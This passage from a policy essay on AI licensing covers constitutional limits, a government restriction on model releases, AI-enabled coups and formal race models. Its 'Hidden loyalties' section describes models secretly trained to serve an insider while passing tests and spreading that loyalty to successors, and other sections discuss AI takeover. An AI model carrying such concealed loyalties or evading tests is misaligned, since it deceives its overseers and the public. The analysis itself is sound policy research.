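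If emergency orders expired after 14 days, the controls on Fable would have ended on 26 June, only four days earlier than they did. A deadline would have affected the negotiations more, because a company that knows when an order will end has less reason to make concessions that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI would also have known how long it was agreeing to wait.

Judicial review is weak under the law the government used, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that courts normally use to review federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution or exceeded the agency's powers, but it can't bring the ordinary claim that officials acted without good reasons. Courts are also slow compared with a model's commercial life. The Pentagon dispute began in February, and the conflicting rulings came in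 August and September. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model, whichever law they use. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

### Constitutional limits on model licensing

A president generally needs a law from Congress to compel a private company to act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because no statute allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. A general licensing system based on export law could therefore be challenged for lacking that authorization, a problem a licensing statute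 would avoid.

Freedom of speech also limits Congress. The courts have not settled whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections regardless. The closest precedent is the government's requirement in the 1990s for an export licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unlawful restraint on the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and the government then relaxed its rules. The argument for protecting weights is weaker than the argument for protecting source code, because programmers read source code to understand ideas and hardly anyone can read billions of weights. It is stronger for research papers, including those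 on cryptography.

If a court treated publishing a model as speech, a licence would need the safeguards set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Supreme Court required the censor to approve a film quickly or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected and a judge had to rule promptly. Applied to AI, these safeguards would shift the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator, removing the feature that makes licensing precautionary. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A company that sells access to a closed model has a weaker claim to be publishing anything, so constitutional law could reinforce the secret framework's apparent exemption for open models.

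Courts can review a system even if the government calls it voluntary. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors notices about titles it disliked and mentioned possible prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship because the distributors were not free in practice to ignore the notices. The government could more easily defend a request to delay a model because of its hacking ability than a request to change its political answers, which would closely resemble the Rhode Island notices.

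The right to due process may protect incumbents better than entrants. It applies when the government takes away something to which a person is already entitled. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could suspend a driver's licence, but a first-time applicant often has no entitlement to protect. The holder of an AI licence could likewise demand a hearing before losing it, while a new developer might have no such right. A statute could reduce this difference by requiring the regulator to approve every applicant that meets its published criteria.

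### What one administration's conduct can prove

The United States government gained a form of control over AI releases without a licensing law, so rejecting such a law would not guarantee that companies stay free of state control. Critics who fear officials' power need to compare a statutory licence with the improvised powers the government already uses, because the statute could give officials less power.

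The episode is weaker evidence about how a permanent licensing agency would behave, because it involved one president, a handful of decisions and a company already feuding with the Pentagon. Critics of licensing can argue that an administration willing to stretch export law would stretch a licensing law too, and supporters can reply that the abuses came from the absence of rules. The ABC case helps to test these arguments because Congress had given broadcast licensing a statute, an established agency and access to the courts. The Federal Communications Commission still opened its early review, but ABC could go to a judge who could block it within months. A licensing law for AI would probably also give companies a remedy for political pressure without preventing officials from applying it.

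That remedy would be much less useful if officials could switch to another law. Congress could prevent this by making the procedure in any of the bills now before it the only lawful way to block a model's release, since courts are most sceptical when a president acts against the will of Congress. Without such a clause, a developer could win its case under the licensing law and still lose access to its market. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it defeated one supply-chain designation but remained subject to the other.

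## From market concentration to concentrated political power

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and the company could not stop the order. The third step of the case against licensing requires either a more powerful developer, one that governments, courts and voters can't restrain, or a government that escapes restraint by controlling the developers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

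### Dominance, influence and rule

A company dominates a market when its customers have few alternatives. It has political influence when officials change their decisions to suit it. It rules when it can make people obey without their consent and they can't remove it from power. Each of these can exist without the other two.

Market dominance and political power don't always go together. The only pharmacy in a remote town dominates its market but has no say in government. Google handles about nine in ten web searches, yet a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had broken antitrust law and later ordered it to share search data with competitors. None of the roughly 17,000 franchised car dealerships in the US is large enough to control the trade, but dealers have persuaded many states to forbid carmakers from selling directly to the public.

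A group with no market share can take power by force alone, as Chile's generals did in September 1973. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the coup, which overthrew President Salvador Allende. His coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 percent in 1970, but this did not help him once the armed forces turned against him.

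The East India Company is a better precedent for critics of licensing. A royal charter of 1600 gave it the sole right to English trade with Asia, which was in effect a licence that nobody else could get. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 and governed much of India. The monopoly helped to pay for the army, but the company went on governing for 45 years after Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813. It lost India only after many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857. A licensed monopoly can therefore grow into a government, but this one depended on its soldiers' obedience.

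No AI company is close to that position today, and the argument is about what a small group could do with much more capable AI. Hadshar observes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about 0.06 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people", which is far beyond what lobbying could achieve.

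### AI that replaces soldiers and officials

The most detailed account is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report analyzes scenarios, so it can show where someone might block a coup but not how likely one is.

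One route to concentrated political power is to replace the people a ruler needs with machines that obey only the ruler. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against him, and martial law ended after about six hours. If such machines had done the soldiers' work, the soldiers' reluctance could not have protected parliament. Machines could similarly prevent tax officials and the engineers who keep the electricity running from resisting a ruler by refusing to work.

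A ruler with such machines might not need a coup. In an interview, Hadshar says she thinks elections, courts and the right to strike could formally remain but lose their effect. A strike, for example, puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers.

Having more AI developers does little to prevent a coup if the person seeking power already heads the government. Four suppliers are no safer than one if all their systems obey the president. Competition could even help that person, because when one developer refuses to supply a system, the government can ask another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead favour training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. A licence or a defence contract could require this training.

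### Hidden loyalties

A second route to political power starts inside an AI developer and does not require control of the government. An insider could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. As developers come to rely on AI to build their next models, the model could pass this loyalty on to its successors. If armed forces and ministries then adopted these models, the insider would gain power over those institutions without their consent.

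Having more developers would reduce the risk from hidden loyalties in AI models. Rival companies employ many of the people best able to find a hidden loyalty, and they would gain customers by exposing it. A government that bought its systems from several developers would also limit the damage one corrupted model could do. These protections weaken if every developer uses the same leading model to write code or produce training data, since a hidden loyalty in that model could spread through the whole industry.

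### Exclusive access to the best systems

Even an openly obedient, unmodified model could help its owner seize power if nobody else had a model as good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow into such an advantage. If growth keeps speeding up, a developer that is slightly ahead pulls further away, even when its rivals follow the same path.

A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose a developer's capability at time *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. A rival follows the same curve *d* months later. The leader's capability divided by the rival's is then

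1 + *d*/(*T* − *t*).

If the rival lags by four months, the leader is 7 percent ahead five years before *T*, 33 percent ahead one year before, and five times as capable as its rival one month before. If capability instead doubled steadily every year, the same lag would keep the leader 26 percent ahead. In reality, developers would run short of chips or electricity before *T*, so the formula describes a tendency over a limited period. But it shows why today's lag of a few months would not guarantee safety later.

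The number of developers near the frontier matters a great deal on this route. Ten companies provide little protection if nine have fallen far behind. A second company with an equally good model can defend other people against the first, or sell them the means to defend themselves.

Licensing could prolong a developer's exclusive access to a model if it applied only to release. During a nine-month review, for example, the developer's staff could keep using the model while nobody else could buy it. The MONITOR Act appears to leave this gap, whereas the SAFE AI draft also covers internal use.

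### One Western project

The clearest test of whether the number of developers matters is the case with only one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or closing all but the leading one. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do essentially all the useful work people can.

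Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and that fewer people would be able to expose its abuses. Outside critics might want to expose them but lack the technical knowledge. The project would also lose a commercial reason to prove that its systems served society rather than their developers.

A sole project would give the public poorer access to advanced AI, because it would lack the strong reason that competing companies have to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. It would also have less reason to sell its best system at all. Hadshar and Davidson think this access would matter far more than access to today's chatbots, because future systems could give their users abilities that people without them could not match.

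A single project would also grow closer to the government. A president has limited time and attention, so officials can work more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government, which might have restrained each other, would become less independent. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would make a coup easier, since a small group could keep the best systems to itself and plant hidden loyalties with less risk of discovery. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in society's future.

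Their best guess is that centralizing would "probably" do more harm than good, because of the danger from concentrated power. They are more confident that nobody should be sure centralizing is a good idea. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

They list several ways they could be wrong. A single project might protect its models from theft when several could not, and regulation might fail to calm a race between companies. China might not speed up in response, giving the United States a longer lead and more time for safety. Someone might design a single project that resists abuse. A good version of one project might also be easier to achieve than a good version of several, though both would depend on competent government. Centralization might also be harder to avoid than they think.

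On that last point, they accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects but doubt that costs alone will reduce it to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. With revenue of $200 billion and a cost of $50 billion each, up to four could break even. Price competition would lower that number, and antitrust law would work against a complete monopoly. Governments can also get involved through defence contracts without merging the companies.

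The note supports critics of licensing less than its conclusion suggests. Forethought's ideas for governing several projects include requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model, which is a training licence. The note therefore treats licensing as a possible way to manage several projects, even though concentrated power is its main objection to a single project.

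### Why a national project worries even its allies

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument against a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Supporters of the race assume that the winner could overpower other countries' armed forces. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if that is true, the few people controlling the system would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, and American democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race would make this worse because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, with little time for public oversight.

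This conclusion depends on the premise that AI would give one state military dominance. If AI instead spread gradually through many countries' economies, no state would gain such an advantage, and the domestic danger would shrink along with the foreign one. The argument is therefore strongest against people who use the prospect of military dominance to justify a national project.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares private projects, a national project and a project led by the United States with its allies. It rates the national project most prone to misuse, which includes using AI to erode democracy from within. The allied project ranks best, followed by private companies. These rankings are one author's judgements. They also place the national project first for security, so a country that chose one to protect its models from theft could become more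 exposed to misuse by its own leaders.

### Howard's argument about full access

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching organization fast.ai, sees a danger even while several developers remain. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) claims that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. He concludes that a regulator that insists on safe models will push developers to offer the public a restricted service and keep the full model to themselves.

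Howard argues that people with the full model have far more power than people with the restricted service. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, which widens the gap. Howard expects others who want power to steal the model, train their own, or seek jobs in the companies and agencies that control access. Howard calls the gap unsustainable and points out that large differences in power have led to violence and subjugation. In Howard's view, a licensing board that decided who could build the best models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

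Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, applies much the same reasoning to companies, arguing that an institution that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as its governor. Konwinski grants that many AI company leaders are thoughtful, but doesn't accept their good intentions as a system of government.

The gap that Howard describes exists without licensing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already choose to keep their best models closed, so a licence would widen the gap mainly by blocking or delaying open-weight models. Howard's claims are also in tension with each other. He wrote that a large company could train its own model for about $100 million and that thieves could easily copy one, which would give many more people full access. He would answer that this leaves the technology with the rich and the unscrupulous while everyone else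 obeys the law. His point about the rich has become stronger, since frontier developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

Publishing every model would narrow the gap without closing it, because of Amodei's point that open weights still favour whoever owns the most chips.

### One government over several developers

Having several AI developers is a weak check on political power if a single government can command them all, as China's control of its many AI services and the US government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. A president who controlled all four developers in a market would have most of the advantages of controlling a monopoly.

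Separate companies still make abuse harder. Each has its own lawyers, staff and owners, so an official who wants secret cooperation has to trust all of them to keep quiet. Hadshar and Davidson's point about a president's limited attention also applies here. Foreign developers are partly beyond any one government's reach, although a government can keep their products out of its own market.

A licence could use the government's power to restrain developers. It could require a company to let outside experts search its models for hidden loyalties, limit how long the company uses a model internally before anyone else may test it, and make the company disclose who can give its most capable systems unrestricted orders. Forethought suggests two stronger measures against a runaway leader. One would make the leading project sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The other would limit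 its lead by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation.

Such conditions would make a licence weaken the leading company, contrary to the usual objection. But they would not restrain a government that wanted the power for itself. Officials who could order a developer to share its models could also choose not to, perhaps in return for favours. They would find it harder to waive conditions that were set in statute and that competitors could enforce in court than conditions that an agency chose for each applicant.

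### Checks inside a single project

People who favour a single project propose building the restraints into it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* outlines one with nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders.

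The design would also let leaders of every founding country shut down the project's data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Rules for training would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single person or country. In case the United States rejected shared shutdown controls, a fellow researcher suggested letting each founding country own some of the chips and destroy its own chips if the others broke the agreement.

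These safeguards are much more specific than a promise of good governance, but half of the computing power would be in the United States. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop any central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Unlike competing companies, which have to satisfy customers to survive, a central project would keep its checks only as long as its governors chose to.

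The plan also includes a licence, under which member countries could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. The project, as the largest developer, would therefore decide whether others could catch up with it. A separate regulator would avoid that conflict of interest. The plan's author still tentatively prefers an international project to the realistic alternatives, but has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

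### The competing danger of AI takeover

Some readers of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis objected that its conclusion depends on a low estimate of the risk that AI systems themselves will seize power from people. If that is likely, they argued, the care taken by the first project to build such systems matters more than the number of projects. One reader thought having only one project would slow progress substantially, leaving more time to learn how to control AI.

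Whether a single project is worthwhile depends heavily on how high the risk of AI takeover is to begin with. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single project would reduce that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a human seizure of power from 2 to 5 percent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover starts at 10 percent, the project lowers it by 2 points, which is less than the 3 points it adds to the risk of a human seizure of power. If the risk of takeover starts at 40 percent, the project lowers it by 8 points and is well worth having. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent and doubt that one project would reduce it much. They acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off.

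A design that makes a human coup easier could also make an AI takeover easier. Plotters who replace soldiers and officials with AI have to trust that AI, and they remove the people who could have stopped it if it turned on them.

### From many developers to four, and from four to one

Licensing is much more likely to reduce the number of frontier developers from eight to four than from four to one. The difference matters because each additional developer adds less protection against abuses of power than the one before. Suppose that each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of exposing a serious abuse and an 80 percent chance of refusing an unlawful government order.

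| Developers | Chance that at least one exposes the abuse | Chance that every developer refuses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94% | 17% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% |
| 1 | 30% | 80% |

Going from eight developers to four lowers the chance of exposure by 18 percentage points, and going from four to one lowers it by another 46. The last column moves the other way, because a government needs only one willing supplier. These percentages are invented, and real developers' choices would not be independent. For example, if the same official could silence all of them, eight developers would offer little more protection than one.

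Arguments against a single project don't automatically apply to a licence that leaves four or five developers, because customers could still change supplier and a discontented engineer could still join a rival, which a single project would rule out. Critics can reasonably worry that a licensing agency would make a later merger easier, since the government would already have legal authority over every company and inspectors inside it, but that depends on what politicians would do next.

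The dangerous scenarios would become more credible if developers kept their best models to themselves for longer, if the leader pulled away as AI did more of the research, or if armed forces adopted AI that obeys one commander, with no person in between who could refuse. If followers consistently stayed a few months behind the leaders, that would be evidence against exclusive access, as would companies publicly exposing faults in each other's models.

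The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon fits either view. *Governing Transformative AI* calls it a warning shot, and the government did punish a company for trying to limit military uses of its AI. But the company was able to refuse publicly and sue, and it won one of its cases. If the same government had owned the only project, perhaps no one would have refused.

Hidden loyalties are easier to study before anything goes wrong. Researchers can plant one in a test model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. If auditors succeeded nearly every time, even with the most capable models, the public would depend less on rival companies to discover hidden loyalties. If they failed repeatedly, relying on a single developer would be much more dangerous.

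## Formal models and experiments on the number of competing developers

A licence that left fewer developers would remove a check on those that remained, but it might also slow the race between them and make an accident less likely. Nobody can rerun the AI industry with a different number of companies, so economists have built mathematical models of the race, and two researchers paid volunteers to play a simple version of it.

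### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the starting point for this literature. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, measures how much each would mind a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

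Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, so the cut also adds *ε*/*n* to its risk of causing a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the added risk, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then

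1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Reducing enmity can help more than removing a team. Halving it lowers the probability for three teams from 67 to 33 percent, whereas removing one of them lowers it only to 50.

More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows its own ability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when it has many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. At *μ* = 5, where ability matters far more than skipped precautions, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent. In this example, extra teams help only where the danger is already small. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that having fewer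 teams is usually safer and suggested encouraging teams to merge.

### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. The model fits licensing reasonably well if the chips and engineers of a developer denied a license pass to the remaining companies.

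The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. When there are fewer firms, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

As an invented example, suppose a safe victory is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, and AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion. But if it drops out and its rivals continue, it expects to lose $60 billion. Staying in with a one-in-three chance of winning reduces that expected loss to about $47 billion, so the firm stays. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes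 a similar "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest at an expected loss. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential.

This reasoning could also explain why companies ask for regulation. A developer might want a rule that slows everyone, itself included, because it expects the race to leave it worse off but would do even worse by quitting alone. That motive is selfish, but it doesn't require a wish to keep out competitors.

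In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can increase both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to what critics of licensing fear. Adding a developer can also help if the newcomer is a cautious public project.

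*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, had a different result. In its model, players push an unsafe activity further without knowing the threshold at which it endangers them all. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A licence that reduced the number of developers from four to two would therefore make the remaining two more reckless in this model. The effect of removing a competitor thus depends on how the model represents the danger, even when every player wants to win.

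### How much delay a racing developer accepts

Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the race between developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper follows developers through a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A developer that uses more reaches the end sooner but has less time to learn how to keep its models safe.

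A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total danger over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Let *V* be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if every developer took one more month. A developer that waits alone achieves only *V*/*N* of that reduction, where *N* is the number of developers. Waiting costs it *r*, because its profits arrive a month later, and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives Gan's condition:

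*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of racing developers | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate | 0.25% |
| *κ* | How much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
| *π* | The prize's share of the industry's total value after the takeoff | 0.5 |

With *κ* at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The condition for three developers is

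3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

or roughly 8.3 percent a month. These are percentages of cumulative hazard, not percentage points of probability. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, an extra month that cut the hazard by this amount would lower it to about 73 percent. A racing developer would refuse any delay that achieved less.

When a rule binds every developer, one of them still wins the prize whatever their common speed, so none loses its competitive position by waiting, and the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard. The condition for waiting becomes *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25 percent a month, about one thirty-third of the threshold for a racing developer.

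### Removing a competitor or binding them all

Gan calculated how the takeoff would go with different numbers of developers, and with three developers under a common rule.

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
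| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, cutting the number of developers from three to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a single rule binding all three lowers it by 69 points. Even a rule that may add no more than a year does better than removing a competitor. Going from five developers to four changes nothing, because both groups already put as much computing into research as the model allows. Licensing is more likely to cause a reduction like the one from five to four than to leave only two developers.

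With one developer, the formula gives a threshold of *r*, the same as under a common rule. A monopolist would therefore also choose the slow pace, and going from two developers to one would lower the probability of catastrophe by another 47 percentage points. But in the earlier hypothetical example of companies exposing each other's abuses, the last steps towards a monopoly removed the most protection. A common rule could slow the race and keep that protection.

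Most licensing proposals test whether a model is safe but do not set the speed of research, so they are not common rules in this sense. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI draft comes closest, because it might limit the growth of capabilities. Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much from going faster, and the model predicts no slowdown. Turning the accord into law would make its audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

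Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the benefit would be lost because developers would respond by racing harder, raising their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety work, the probability would be 4 percent. A licence that required extra safety work could therefore keep all three competitors and still help about as much as removing one.

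Restraining only one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that a credible commitment by one firm would lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up slightly if the prize is small. Amodei's preference for limiting the best models and leaving followers free could have a similar weakness. However, Gan's developers start level, so the model doesn't describe a leader with a long head start.

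A common rule would need enforcement, because any developer that secretly broke it would improve its chances of winning. If everyone obeyed, the rule would preserve the leaders' positions, like any slowdown that applies equally to all.

### Publishing every finding at once

Immediate publication of all capability findings would also remove the race in Gan's model. No developer could get ahead, because every discovery would reach all of them at once. Each developer's research would advance everyone's models, so a developer's effects on its own arrival date and on the shared danger would shrink in the same proportion. Each developer would then face the same trade-off between speed and danger as under a common rule, and would choose the same slow pace.

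Real releases fall short of this ideal because a developer can delay publication, which gives it a head start in the meantime, and can hold back its most valuable research. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Limiting publication to domestic developers would require some way to keep the findings from spreading abroad.

Today's open-weight models are even further from the ideal. The best ones appear months after comparable closed models, and their weights don't reveal all the methods used to train them. Gan's result therefore supports a complete exchange of research, which no leading company practises, and gives only limited support to ordinary open-weight releases. In a complete exchange, each developer would also have a strong reason to withhold a breakthrough while reading everyone else's, so somebody would have to check that all of them were publishing.

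### The assumptions behind the percentages

Gan assumed three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and took these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that made them do so. The 75 percent figure for three developers is therefore an input to the model, and the figures for other numbers of developers follow from it.

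The results are sensitive to how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, the probability of catastrophe with three racing developers would be 49 percent, slightly lower than the 53 percent with two developers in the original version. Policies that reduce the reward for being first might therefore work as well as removing a competitor. One example is Forethought's idea of making a leading project sell its rivals the weights of less advanced models.

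If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. If it starts below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed level of research spending. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the probability for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than a general estimate. The model also can't reproduce that spending if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. In that case, keeping the original value of *κ* makes the developers race even faster, so the failure isn't evidence that a short takeoff would be safe.

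Gan also assumes that adding a developer doesn't change the total danger if everyone keeps the same speed. In an alternative version, each new developer brings its own danger. The overall risk rises with every developer added, from one to five, so cutting five to four would reduce it. Individual developers may still slow down as their number grows, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all stand to lose.

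The model counts only catastrophes in which AI fails or escapes its developers' control. It leaves out criminals who misuse AI and leaders who abuse the power it gives them. Both dangers are central to the arguments for and against licensing, so the model can't be used to determine whether licensing reduces the total danger. The same gap affects the result on publication, because findings shared with every developer could also reach someone building a weapon.

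### When rivals restrain each other

Competition can produce restraint if rivals see the danger and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change their speed at any moment. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities exceed it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

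The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can pace each other, with the leader waiting for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A public standard might help most here by giving both firms the same expectation, even if nobody had the power to refuse a licence.

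Starting level with each other and with safety knowledge, the two firms earn at least as much by pacing as by racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Here *λ* is the constant hazard rate of racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which each firm's profit grows when both race. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing is at least as profitable as racing once the hazard reaches 10 percent a year. If safety advances at four-fifths of the maximum speed, the threshold falls to 4 percent, because the firms give up less growth by waiting.

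These firms behave better than those in the "suicide region" partly because they have more to gain from continuing peacefully. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns ongoing profits that depend on its own and its rival's capabilities, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms race for control of a decisive advantage. Developers may therefore restrain each other if they expect to keep competing for customers, but may not if they expect a single permanent winner.

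The models also give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when no team knew how capable any team was. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the older model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Real developers make new decisions every few months, so the newer result is more relevant to them. It supports requiring companies to disclose the capabilities of their internal models, which a law can do without creating a licence.

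Fudenberg and Koh modelled only two developers, so neither result shows whether restraint would survive among five. Cooperation usually becomes harder as a group grows, because each member has more rivals to watch. But fear of disaster also restrains the firms in this model, and more rivals would not remove that fear.

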